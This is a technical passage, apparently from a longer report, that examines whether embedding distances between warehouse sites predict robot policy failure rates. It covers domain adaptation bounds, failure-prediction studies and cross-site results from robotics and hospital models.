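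Each mean is taken over all pairs of frames, and K measures how similar two points are. A common choice is K(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points much further apart than σ. The main weakness is that the result depends on σ. For the eight points, MMD² is about 0.08 when σ is 3.2. When σ is 22, all the points count as similar and MMD² is nearly 0. When σ is 0.2, each point is similar only to itself and MMD² is 0.5, but two separate samples of four frames from A would also give 0.5 unless some of the frames were nearly identical.

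Engineers can also train a classifier to tell the sites apart. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, convert its error rate e into the *proxy A-distance*, where the letter A has nothing to do with warehouse A:

d = 2(1 − 2e).

The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5) and 2 when it never errs. In the example, the best straight line puts three of the eight points on the wrong side, so the distance is 0.5. A curved boundary can separate all eight, which gives 2. The main weakness is that the distance cannot exceed 2, so two warehouses that differ only in the logo on the wall can be as far apart as a warehouse and a hospital. The engineers should also measure e on frames held back from training, because a flexible classifier may memorize its training frames.

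The *nearest-neighbor distance* matches every frame from B with the most similar reference frame, here a frame from A, and averages the gaps. Madan and colleagues use the cosine version:

D = mean over b of the smallest value of 1 − (a·b)/(|a||b|).

The expression is 0 for two points in the same direction from the origin and 1 for two at right angles. In the example, every point from B has a neighbor from A at a distance of 0.2, so D is 0.2. Unlike the other three distances, D can change when the sites swap roles. If A operates day and night and B only by day, B may be very close to A while A is far from B. This asymmetry is useful for judging whether A's record covers B. D's main weakness is that it doesn't account for how often a condition occurs. If a forklift appears in one frame from A and in a third of the frames from B, that one frame can make B look well covered, even though A's record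 contains almost no experience with forklifts.

None of these formulas uses data on failures. Guillory and colleagues found that Fréchet distance and MMD did not reliably predict the accuracy of image classifiers on naturally changed data.

### General-purpose and policy embeddings

The choice of network matters as much as the choice of formula. Engineers can use a general-purpose vision network such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, or DINO, which Meta trained on images without captions. Or they can take an embedding from inside the robot's own policy, called a *policy embedding*.

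General-purpose embeddings change with almost any visual difference, whether or not it affects the robot. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that similarity between such embeddings depends partly on the camera model and image compression. Two identical warehouses could therefore have embeddings some distance apart because their cameras came from different makers.

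These networks also differ in what they capture. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared how well they separate objects from their surroundings. DINOv2 scored 0.42 and CLIP 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match. CLIP captures an image's overall content well but is less suited to locating things within it, so a pallet sticking half a meter into an aisle may barely change the embedding. Konz and colleagues show that distances computed with networks trained on ordinary photographs miss anatomical features in medical scans. Such distances could also miss features in depth images, which look unlike photographs too.

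A policy embedding reflects the distinctions that helped the policy choose actions during training. *Enhancing Vision-Based Policies with Omni-View and Cross-Modality Knowledge Distillation for Mobile Robots* (2026) tests this in simulated scenes with identical layouts but different appearances. At the same position in each scene, the robot should move the same way, so its embeddings should be nearly equal. Networks that used depth information came close to this. The paper also checks that different views still give different embeddings, because otherwise a network that returned the same numbers for every frame would get a perfect score.

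A policy embedding can leave out something important. If no people appeared in the policy's training data, nothing in that training would have made the embedding change when a person walks into view. Frames from B, where forty people pass every hour, could then land among the frames from A's empty aisles. The distance between the sites would be small because the policy doesn't respond to people, and that same failure makes the robot dangerous at B.

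An experiment in *Mobi-π* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such omissions occur in practice. The system chooses where a mobile robot should stand before it starts a task by comparing the view from each candidate position with the opening frames of the training demonstrations. When the system compared DINO features for each small patch of the image, the simulated robot closed a door in 62% of trials and switched on a microwave in 37%. When it used a single DINO embedding for the whole image, or the policy's own embedding, the success rates were at most 41% and 7%. The researchers suggest that the policy embedding may ignore cues about the viewpoint because training rewarded only correct actions. If so, a policy can be very sensitive to camera position even though its embedding changes little when the camera moves.

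The two kinds of embedding don't always differ this much. *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) used each kind to match unfamiliar scenes with familiar ones. Both worked with a new background. With new objects, the robot swept up trash in 37% of trials using DINO and 33% using the policy embedding, and it never put an object in a cup with either.

A representation can also make two sites appear more similar by discarding information. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label parts of speech in financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the proxy A-distance was 1.796 and the program mislabeled 25% of words. Random projections of those features cut the distance to 0.223 but raised the error to 56%. Another representation had almost the same distance, 0.211, but an error of 22%. The program with random projections also did badly on its own training data,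 so checking its performance there would have revealed the problem. If site A's aisles are empty, a similar check there would not reveal that a representation had discarded information about people, because the robot can work well without it.

Computing both distances therefore seems sensible. If the general-purpose distance is large and the policy distance is small, somebody should look at the frames that cause the difference and decide whether the robot ought to react to what they show.

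### Frames that misrepresent the site

If a team records site A during the night shift and site B at noon, the distance between their embeddings will mostly reflect the difference in daylight. Two recordings of A at those hours might be just as far apart. The team can check by recording A on several days and measuring the distances between those recordings. The distance from A to B is little evidence that the sites differ unless it is clearly larger than the distances between recordings of A.

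Cameras cause similar trouble. Automatic exposure brightens dark scenes, which can hide a difference in lighting between the sites. It can also make an ordinary aisle look dark when a bright doorway is in view. Engineers can avoid this by recording both sites with one camera at fixed settings. But the robots at B will use their own cameras, perhaps mounted a little differently, so the engineers also need frames from those cameras.

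A large number of frames can make a comparison look more precise than it is. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames per second yields 18,000 frames, but if the robot waits at a shelf for one of those minutes, 1,800 of them are nearly identical. The number of separate places and occasions recorded is a better guide to how much can be learned from the sample.

Rare events are harder to detect. Suppose one frame in 10,000 at B shows a worker stepping out from a blind corner. A random sample of 5,000 frames has a 61% chance of containing no such frame. Even if the sample contains one, it barely changes the average. If 4,999 frames have a nearest-neighbor distance of 0.05 and the frame with the worker has 0.9, the average is 0.0502. The engineers should therefore look at the most distant frames individually. For events that appear in no frame, they have to rely on the list of site attributes, where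 someone can record a blind corner even if no worker has been seen stepping out from it.

### Distance from the training data

Many robot tools measure how far a reading lies from the policy's training data rather than from another site's data. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes one for humanoid robots in shops. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the center of a cluster relative to the cluster's spread in that direction. The tool classes the robot's state as familiar, somewhat unfamiliar or very unfamiliar, using limits based on the distances within the training data. It shows which joints account for a deviation.

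*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly scores new readings against a stored set of reference data. It tested nearest-neighbor scores based on one, five and ten neighbors, but found the Mahalanobis distance the most stable.

These scores can help decide when to stop a robot, but they do not show whether A's record applies to B. Suppose the embeddings of the training data are centered at (0, 0), those from A at (3, 0) and those from B at (−3, 0), and that the horizontal axis happens to track brightness, with brighter scenes to the right. Both sites are 3 units from the training data, but they are 6 units from each other. A clean record at A shows that the policy works in brighter light than it was trained on, but not whether it works in dimmer light.

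Conversely, if A and B both center on (3, 0), a monitor would flag both as unfamiliar, but A's record would be highly relevant to B because the robot has already worked under those conditions. The reference frames for deciding whether to share evidence should come from the demands in A's record.

### What a small distance guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how much worse a predictor can do in a new setting. Their theory covers yes-or-no predictions, so consider one part of a robot's software, a program h that decides from a camera frame whether the aisle is clear. Let H be the class of programs to which h belongs. Apart from sampling error, the bound is

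ε_B(h) ≤ ε_A(h) + ½ d_HΔH(A, B) + λ.

The term ε_A(h) is the share of frames at A on which h gives the wrong answer, and ε_B(h) is the same for B.

The middle term measures the difference between the sites. Any two programs in H disagree at some rate at A and at some rate at B. Half of d_HΔH is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs in H. New paint on the walls adds nothing to this term if it changes no program's answer.

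The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, ε_A plus ε_B, that any single program in H can achieve. Call that program h*.

Whenever h is wrong at B, either it disagrees with h* or h* is wrong too. So ε_B(h) is at most the rate of disagreement at B plus the error of h* at B. The disagreement at B exceeds the disagreement at A by at most ½ d_HΔH. The disagreement at A is at most the sum of the two programs' errors there, since at least one must be wrong whenever they differ. Combining these three inequalities proves the bound.

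Putting numbers into it is much harder. If the engineers estimate the divergence from m frames per site, they have to add

4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where v, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class H is, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For linear classifiers on embeddings of 512 numbers, v is 513. At 95% confidence, this term falls below 0.1 only with about 29 million independent frames from each site. The engineers cannot simply insert the proxy A-distance either. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, training a classifier gives a lower bound on the divergence, and the theorem needs an upper one. They add that their own experiment, on product reviews, had far too little data for the bound to produce meaningful numbers. If the error at A is 0.001, promising at most 0.002 at B would require the other terms to total no more than 0.001. The bound is useful mainly because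 it lists what a claim about B depends on.

A small distance guarantees little unless λ is also small. For example, a program might judge from a photograph whether the gripper can lift one of the identical cartons that hold paper tissues at A and tins at B. Every embedding distance is 0, but the right answer is always yes at A and always no at B. A program that is right about a photograph at A is therefore wrong about the same photograph at B, so λ is 1, and the bound allows the program to be wrong every time at B.

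The engineers cannot estimate λ from unlabeled frames. That takes correct labels from B, and Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough of those would not need the source data. For product reviews, they treat λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. The engineers need a comparable reason to believe that similar-looking frames call for the same action at A and B. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that reducing the divergence may not help if no single predictor does well in both settings.

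*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that a distance of zero guarantees errors when the right answers occur in different proportions at the two sites. Suppose something blocks the aisle in 1% of frames at A and 20% at B. If the embeddings have the same distribution at both sites, any program that relies on them will label the same share of frames "blocked" at both, so its error rates at the two sites must add up to at least 19 percentage points. If staff know that B's aisles are blocked much more often and the policy embedding still shows no difference, the engineers should suspect the embedding.

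### When actions determine the next frame

The bound assumes that each site supplies a fixed distribution of frames, whatever the program decides, but a robot's actions change what its camera captures next. Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *VANE*, where they let a policy keep learning during use. Each update would change the robot's movements, and therefore the observations needed to judge the update. So they leave the old version in control, test the update on a copy, and adopt it only if it predicts later frames better.

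The same problem affects site comparisons. Suppose a technician carries a camera along the planned route at B, and the frames closely match those from A. On its first run, the robot turns slightly late because of a reflection and ends up facing the racking at an angle that appears in neither recording. Its next action is then less reliable and may take it further off course, so a difference that affects only a few frames on the planned route can affect many on the route the robot takes. Even if errors are independent, a task with 200 decisions and an error rate of 0.001 per decision has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

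Having a person drive the robot while the policy only proposes actions solves part of the problem. The engineers learn what the policy would do in situations that the driver creates, but not what situations the policy would create. To collect frames from those situations, they have to let the policy control the robot at B, under supervision and perhaps at low speed. Each of those runs also ends in a success or a failure, which is more direct evidence about B than any distance between frames.

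## Do embedding distances predict failure rates?

A distance between two sets of frames is useful to the engineers at B only if robots tend to fail more often where the distance is larger. Testing this requires experiments that measure both the distance and the failures under the same conditions. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) did this with a robot arm.

### One robot arm, twelve conditions

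The RoboART method predicts how often a policy will succeed under a new condition without running the robot there. It starts from camera images taken under normal conditions at the start of an attempt. An image-editing model alters them to show the new condition, for example by turning the light blue or adding a person beside the table. It makes four versions of each image, and a second model picks the best one or rejects all four. RoboART then computes each edited image's policy embedding and its average cosine distance from the embeddings of the nearest few training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, RoboART flags the image as abnormal.

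Both policies in the experiment succeeded in about 65% of attempts under normal conditions, so the researchers set the threshold to flag about 35% of the normal images that they had kept out of training. If the same threshold flags 80% of the images edited to show blue light, RoboART predicts a 20% success rate under blue light. The share of normal images flagged matches the normal failure rate because the researchers set the threshold that way, but the flagged images need not be the ones on which the robot would fail.

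To check the predictions, the researchers ran each of two policies at least 20 times in each of twelve conditions, making more than 500 attempts to grasp an object from a table. The conditions were three colors of light, three table colors, four added objects, a person standing close by, and a different table height. The hybrid policy used a conventional motion planner for part of each movement. The other was a plain diffusion policy, which starts with a random movement and gradually removes the noise.

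For one policy, changing the table height cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted which change would lower success more. The next table compares its predictions with the measured success rates across all twelve conditions. The last two rows come from a separate check, in which the researchers replaced the edited images with about 20 real ones per condition.

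| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that RoboART ranked the conditions correctly, and 0 would mean that its ranking was unrelated to the true one. The average error is the average gap between predicted and measured success rates, so 0.10 means ten percentage points.

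Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly within the noise of measuring a success rate from 20 attempts, which seems too generous. A single rate measured from 20 attempts can easily be off by 0.20, but the average error over many such rates should be no more than about 0.09. Noise could therefore explain most of the hybrid policy's 0.10, but only about half of the other policy's 0.19.

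The correlations are also rather uncertain because they rest on only twelve conditions. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.6 from twelve points is compatible with a true value from just above 0 to nearly 0.9. The conditions are also not very independent, since three are light colors and three are table colors.

### From edited images to real ones

The last two rows of the table matter most to the engineers at B, who would have real images. For the hybrid policy, the average error doubled with real images. The researchers point out that these predictions used a fifth as many images, which makes them noisier. But sampling 20 images and 20 attempts per condition should produce an average error of at most about 13 points, so the smaller sample probably doesn't explain all of the 20-point error.

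With the plain diffusion policy and real images, the normal procedure flagged most of what the robot saw in the changed conditions. The researchers judged the threshold too strict and reset it as if the policy's normal success rate were 80% instead of 65%. They suspected that 70 normal images were too few for an embedding of more than 260,000 numbers. Engineers at B would find it hard to make the same correction, because if RoboART flagged most of their frames, they could not tell whether the threshold was too strict or the robot was going to fail.

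The engineers would also have to choose the number of neighbors and the number of training images to compare with. Across the settings that Majumdar and colleagues tried with edited images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the other policy. Their main results come from settings that gave correlations near the top of both ranges. At a new site, the engineers would have to choose settings before they had seen any failures to test them against.

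The method is probably most useful for ranking conditions. The researchers collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART predicted would be worst for the hybrid policy. After the policy was trained further on these, its success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. The researchers did not test whether demonstrations from three other conditions would have helped as much, so the experiment doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. Still, an engineer with a week for supervised testing at B could reasonably start with the areas that such a method ranks worst.

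### One bench, and common failures

All twelve conditions used the same arm in the same laboratory, and each mainly changed one thing, whereas Warehouses A and B differ in many ways. Majumdar and colleagues note that their method would miss hidden differences such as an object's weight. The method also uses only the first image of each attempt, so it cannot detect anything that goes wrong later.

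An average error of ten points may be acceptable for a policy that fails a third of the time, but it is a hundred times the failure rate of 0.001 that the engineers claim at A. To match that rate, the threshold has to flag one normal image in a thousand. RoboART's formula needs at least 999 held-out images for this, and with exactly 999 it sets the threshold at the distance of the most unusual one. A dirty lens in one frame could then determine how much of B looks abnormal. For a failure rate of one in a million, the formula needs 999,999 images. Even with that many, nobody would know whether the most unusual images are the ones that precede the rarest failures, since the experiment tested the link only for frequent failures.

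The experiment also counted only failed grasps. The person beside the table made little difference to the success rate, but the experiment did not measure how close the arm came to the person.

### When distance stops mattering

Distance can also predict failure at one stage of a policy's training but not at a later one. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball with a low-cost arm, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations. He placed the ball at ten fixed positions and measured how far each was from the nearest ball position in the training data. Unlike an embedding distance, this distance in millimeters on a board is easy to interpret.

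The two positions furthest from the 12 demonstrations in the smallest training set, at 60 mm and 38 mm, were also the hardest, with success rates of 22% and 25%. The easiest position, with a success rate of 45%, was 9 mm away. Over the ten positions, the rank correlation between distance and success was −0.63 (p = 0.053). But these success rates combine policies trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. The correlation was −0.53 for policies trained on 12 demonstrations and +0.15 for those trained on 200, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with only ten positions.

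By then, every test position lay within 11 mm of a training example. The remaining failures had other causes, and differences of a few millimeters had no visible effect. The same may well happen with warehouses. If B is already close to everything the robot has handled, a slightly smaller distance is no reason to expect fewer failures. Cowling also cautions that distance was confounded with other features of the layouts. At the hardest position, for example, the ball was partly outside the camera's view.

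Pooling the data would have made distance look more useful than it was. Across all ten positions and all five training set sizes, the correlation between distance and performance was −0.65. But more demonstrations both shorten the distances and improve the policy, so the two would be correlated even if distance had no effect of its own. Among policies with equally large training sets, the average correlation was only −0.26, which could be chance. An engineer comparing many sites could make the same mistake if the more distant sites run an older version of the policy.

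As in the RoboLab simulations, light affected some policies much more than others. Cowling tested the arm in a dimmer room than the one in the demonstrations. One version of a diffusion policy moved the arm from its resting position in 2 of 50 attempts in the dim room and 16 of 50 in brighter light. For another policy, SmolVLA, the figures were 32 and 36. The distance between general-purpose embeddings of the two lighting conditions would be the same for both policies.

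Cowling found that the policy with the smallest errors on held-out demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts on the robot. The most common failure in the study was that the arm did not start moving, which could not appear in the demonstrations because a person always moved the arm. A camera survey of B could have a similar gap. If a technician walks the route without stopping, the survey may contain few frames of what the robot sees when it is standing still and has to decide to move.

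### Unfamiliar scenes and real failures

Some researchers try to predict failures while the robot is running, and their results help to distinguish unfamiliar scenes from scenes where the robot fails. Embedding distance doesn't separate the two, because an unfamiliar scene can be harmless and a robot can fail in a scene that looks entirely familiar.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a warning system called FIPER and tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. FIPER uses two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the policy embedding is. The researchers train one network on data from successful runs to copy the outputs of another, fixed network. The copy is accurate for familiar embeddings and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the gap between their outputs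 is the score. The second score measures how scattered the movements are when the policy proposes many for the same image. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores have been high for a short time.

The FIPER paper compares its detector with several others. The one closest to a plain embedding distance measures how far each embedding lies from the nearest cluster of embeddings from successful runs. It raised a false alarm in 76% of successful runs, so the robot often succeeded in situations that looked new.

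The scatter of the proposed movements predicted failure better than unfamiliarity did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, FIPER's unfamiliarity score alone reached 0.67, the scatter score 0.74, and the two together 0.78. The combination caught 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues also picked each method's settings by its performance on these same tasks, so all the methods would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

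Engineers could try the scatter score at B before the robot moves, by having the policy propose movements for recorded frames. Much more scatter at B than at A would be a reason to worry. But FIPER's results come from frames the robot captured during its own attempts, including some after an earlier mistake. A survey of B would contain no such frames, so the score might work less well on the survey's frames.

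Robot policies can fail often even in familiar scenes. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran the policy OpenVLA on five simulated tasks. It failed in 43 of 100 attempts with unaltered images, in 83 with a black rectangle covering part of each image, and in none with altered colors. A detector that measures only novelty would wrongly rank the images with altered colors as riskier than the originals.

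The last result is strange, since wrong colors have no obvious way to help a policy succeed every time. A fault in the experiment might be responsible, and somebody should repeat the experiment before relying on the result. The 43 failures with unaltered images don't depend on that result, and they are enough to show that the failure rate can be high even when the distance is nearly zero.

Mahato and Ren also trained a detector to recognize the moments before a failure from the numbers inside the policy. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a random moment shortly before a failure higher than a random earlier one, and guessing gives 0.5. The detector reached 0.972 for attempts with the black rectangle, the kind of change they had trained it on, but only 0.689 when they shifted the image instead. Even the 0.972 figure overstates its performance, because the training and test attempts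 used the same tasks and starting positions. When they set an alarm threshold, the detector gave more than three warnings per attempt with unaltered images.

### The record from image classifiers

Researchers tested these distances on image classifiers before they tried them on robots. The classifiers are older and simpler than today's robot policies, but researchers can count their errors over many thousands of images, so noise is much less of a problem.

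Guillory and colleagues looked for a formula to predict a classifier's accuracy from the distance between two sets of images. Using twelve kinds of classifier, they fitted the formula on photographs they had artificially altered, for example by blurring them, and then applied it to images that differed in how people had collected them, such as sketches instead of photographs. Assuming that accuracy would stay the same gave an average error of 23 points. Using maximum mean discrepancy reduced the error to 10 points, but distances based on telling the two sets of images apart brought no significant improvement.

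The best predictor was the difference of confidences, which is the change in a classifier's average confidence between two sites, rather than a distance between embeddings. A classifier may be overconfident, but the amount of overconfidence may stay roughly constant, in which case accuracy falls by about as much as confidence does. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 95% at A, where it is right 90% of the time, and an average confidence of 80% at B. The difference is 15 points, so the predicted accuracy at B is 75%. This subtraction had an average error of about 7 points, and a version with a fitted formula had an error of 5.

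On artificial changes held out from the fitting, the Fréchet distance did as well as confidence, with an average error of about 4 points. So the distance could work well for changes similar to those used to fit the formula and badly for others. If the engineers at A calibrated a distance by dimming the lamps and moving a few boxes, the classifier results suggest that its success there would be weak evidence that it could predict failure rates at B.

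Confidence can also be a poor predictor of failure. On a set of photographs that other researchers had chosen because classifiers got them wrong, the estimate from the difference of confidences was off by 39 points. A robot's worst hazards are likely to arise in similar situations, where its policy is wrong but its confidence stays high.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, show that a classifier's accuracy can differ substantially between sets of images that are almost equally far from its training data. They measured the Fréchet distance between the training images and several sets of artificially damaged ones. Two sets had distances of 223.36 and 224.04, but the classifier was right on 61% of one and 47% of the other. With maximum mean discrepancy, two sets had distances of 87.63 and 88.35, and the classifier's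 accuracies were 67% and 48%.

These pairs were hand-picked, and a distance could still be right on average, as it was for artificial changes in the earlier study. But an engineer usually has one target site and can't know whether it is one of the exceptions. Xie and colleagues suggest that the exceptions arise because a distance counts every change in the embedding, including changes that have little effect on the classifier's answer. A modest change that moves images across the boundary between two answers causes more errors than a large one that moves them parallel to it.

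They therefore measure how far apart the classifier's groups of images lie instead. If the images it labels as cats and those it labels as dogs form well-separated clusters, it is probably right about most of them. For the damaged images in one of their tests, this measure accounted for 97% of the variation in accuracy. The measure might help with a program that labels an aisle clear or blocked, but it is much harder to apply to a policy that outputs continuous movements, because there are no labels to group the images by.

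### Predictions between real hospitals

None of the robot experiments above compared one working site with another. Medical researchers have compared hospitals, for programs that read tissue slides or predict illness. A hospital resembles a warehouse in that it has its own equipment, mix of cases and habits.

Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*, tested programs that look for breast cancer in lymph node images, using slides from a hospital in another country. They grouped the new slides by type of operation and type of tumor, and compared each group with the original test slides. The Fréchet distance correlated with the loss of performance at 0.70 when they computed it from the 64 patches of each slide that most influenced the program's answer, and at 0.49 when they used the average of all patches. Comparing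 the parts of a scene that the program uses seems to help, and for a robot these might be the shelf and the gripper rather than the ceiling.

The difference of confidences, the best method for ordinary photographs, had a correlation of −0.29 here, so it tended to point in the wrong direction. So a method's success in one field is a poor reason to trust it in another. The 0.70 is not very reliable either, because all the new slides came from one hospital, the groups overlapped, and the researchers tried different numbers of patches before settling on 64.

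They also found that the programs did better on the most common type of tumor at the new hospital than on the original slides. A distance is never negative, so it can't show whether a change makes the work easier or harder. If B has wider aisles and better lighting than A, its distance from A may be large and its failure rate low. The engineers would need to look at what differs between the sites as well as the size of the distance.

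In a much larger study, *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict acute kidney injury from the records of one American health system and tested it at five others. For moderate and severe cases, its AUROC was 0.81 on later patients at the original system, and ranged from 0.80 at the best new site to 0.68 at the worst.

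Song and colleagues then derived a way to predict how well a program would transfer. The survey *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* describes it as an adjusted form of maximum mean discrepancy that estimates how much worse the transferred program will do than one refitted to local data. This is very close to what the engineers at B want. But five target systems provide only five points for checking the prediction, even though they cover hundreds of thousands of hospital stays. A distance can also compare only the variables that both sites record, and all six systems had only 1,933 of the original system's 38,920 variables in common. Warehouses are likely to have the same problem.

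The kidney study traced the loss of accuracy to differences in the risk factors, and a more recent study found the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained programs at four Boston-area hospitals in one health system to predict which patients would return within 30 days. The programs averaged 0.661 at the hospital where they were trained and 0.616 at the others, on a scale from 0 to 1 where catching readmissions and avoiding false alarms both raise the score.

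The researchers then tried to remove the effect of different patient populations. If the target hospital had more women, for example, they gave women more weight when training the program at the source hospital. This did not improve the predictions. One likely reason is that the same fact about a patient predicted different outcomes at different hospitals. A longer stay went with fewer readmissions at one hospital and more at two others. Hospitals could differ in this way even if the distance between them were zero.

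The evidence has a weakness, because most of these programs predicted poorly even at the hospitals where they were trained, so they had little accuracy to lose or recover. One hospital was also easier to predict than the rest, and a program trained elsewhere did nearly as well there as the hospital's own. Similarly, a warehouse with wide aisles and uniform boxes might be easy for a robot regardless of how closely it resembles the place where the robot worked before.

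Refitting the program with local results helped more reliably. At one of the health systems in the kidney study, it raised the AUROC for predicting any kidney injury from 0.71 to 0.83. The review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* describes a simpler program that transferred moderately well to five Chinese hospitals and also improved after refitting. But refitting requires records of which local patients fell ill, which comparing inputs can't provide. The equivalent for warehouse B is a count of the robot's failures there.

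## How closely do failure rates agree between sites, and how much data shows it?

Testing whether a distance between sites predicts a difference in failure rates requires failure rates from several sites, and very few have been published for robots. Most laboratories test a policy only in their own building. Warehouse operators presumably keep counts for every site but have little reason to publish them. Nearly all the published cases are about task failures, and in most of them something besides the site also changed.

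### One policy in several places

Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) come closest to a multi-site test in *Contact-Anchored Policies*. Their policy takes a camera image and the point in space where the gripper should touch the object. They trained the picking version on 14,606 demonstrations that people recorded with a handheld gripper in 289 places. They tested it on four kinds of robot, and sent the trained policy, with set-up instructions and a test procedure, to groups at the robot maker Hello Robot, the research institute Ai2 and the University of California, Los Angeles.

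In Cui and colleagues' own tests, the policy picked up the object in 83% of attempts on a Stretch robot, 83% on an XArm, 79% on a Franka and 70% on a UR3e. The three outside groups got 88%, 79% and 72%. Cui and colleagues conclude that the two sets of results "broadly line up". They call the outside tests independent, though each outside group had a co-author on the paper.

This agreement is hard to judge because the paper doesn't say how many attempts the outside groups made. If the true rates were equal and each group made 100 attempts, as the researchers did on each of their fixed arms, chance would produce a spread as wide as 72% to 88% about one time in 50. With 50 attempts each, it would do so about one time in seven.

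Repeated attempts at the same object may add less information than attempts at new ones, because a robot that drops an awkward object once will probably drop it again. On each fixed arm, the researchers made ten attempts at each of ten objects. They report 83% ± 17.9 points for the XArm. If that is a 95% interval, the 100 attempts gave only about as much information as 20 independent ones, since 100 independent attempts would have a margin of about ± 7 points. With samples that small, a 16-point gap between two groups could easily arise by chance.

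The robot also changed between many of these tests. Cui and colleagues attribute the low result on the UR3e to its short reach, and they say such tests check system integration as much as the policy. Failure rates at two warehouses with identical robots might therefore agree more closely than those at these laboratories did. But warehouses probably differ from one another more than research laboratories do.

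Results for a widely used policy from different papers can't be combined to compare sites if the tasks, robots and training also differ. In tests by Cui and colleagues, a version of π0.5 picked up the object in 25% of attempts. In *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 was the best policy on real robots, with a success rate of 12.8% across 18 tasks. The tasks, robots and training all differed between the two papers, so we can't infer anything about the sites from the gap between 25% and 12.8%.

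Some researchers have tried to remove such differences by building copies of the same robot. *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes a low-cost three-fingered hand and four-legged walker that other laboratories could build. It reports that results carried over to copies at other institutions, and that a policy trained on one copy produced the desired behavior on another. This is encouraging, but a policy can produce the desired behavior on both copies and still fail twice as often on one of them.

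### Rankings and rates

The largest multi-site effort, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), compares policies with each other rather than failure rates between sites. Its network consists of seven academic institutions that use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator receives two policies without knowing which they are, sets up any scene and task, runs both policies under closely matched conditions, and records which did better. Evaluators made 612 such comparisons of seven policies.

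The standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(policy 1 beats policy 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − θ₂))).

A ranking of policies depends only on the differences between their abilities. Suppose one policy succeeds in 90% of attempts at site A and 30% at site B, while another succeeds in 80% and 20%. The first policy ranks higher at both sites, but it fails seven times as often at B as at A. The managers of B can therefore use the ranking from A to help decide which robot to buy, but not to predict how often it will fail.

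Even rankings may change with the task. Atreya and colleagues note that a specialized policy can win on one set of tasks and lose overall, so they add terms to the model for task difficulty and for each policy's performance on the task. Their evaluators also score how far each attempt got, from 0 to 100, but they choose their own tasks, so a low average score at one university might only mean that its evaluators prefer hard tasks.

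### Variation without a change of site

Failure rates also vary at a single site, and the engineers need to know by how much before they attribute a difference to the site. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built a station where a robot arm attempts a task, a trained program judges the result, and the robot puts everything back for the next attempt. They ran one policy through nine rounds of 50 attempts at opening a drawer. In the first seven rounds, the success rate stayed within about ten percentage points either way, which is roughly what chance would produce with 50 attempts. The success rate began to fall after about eight hours. The researchers attribute this to overheated motors and now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours.

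The station, the lamp and the policy were the same throughout. If A's record covered only the first hours of each shift and B's covered whole shifts, the effect of hot motors could easily be mistaken for a difference between the warehouses. Zhou and colleagues also explain that laboratories struggle to reproduce each other's set-ups, even with the same objects and hardware, because policies are sensitive to the lighting, the camera angle and the type of robot.

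Different ways of counting failures can also look like differences between sites. When a motor fails during an attempt, the AutoEval system discards the attempt and repeats it, and many of these motor failures followed harsh contact with the scene. This makes sense for comparing policies on a task, but the discarded attempts are probably the most interesting ones for someone studying hazardous failures. The system also wrongly recorded three attempts as successes in a check of 50. An error of that size would hide any difference between a site with 1% failures and a site with 2%.

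Miscounting can make a task failure more serious. In one experiment by Cui and colleagues, a program checked whether the robot had opened a cabinet before letting it reach inside. The program sometimes counted a half-open door as open, and the robot then hit the door.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) measures variation between robots of one model. The researchers trained shared policies on pooled data from up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots practicing five tasks, such as folding a shirt or packing a phone. They then tested each policy on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 attempts on each. The paper reports 54 such pairs of results.

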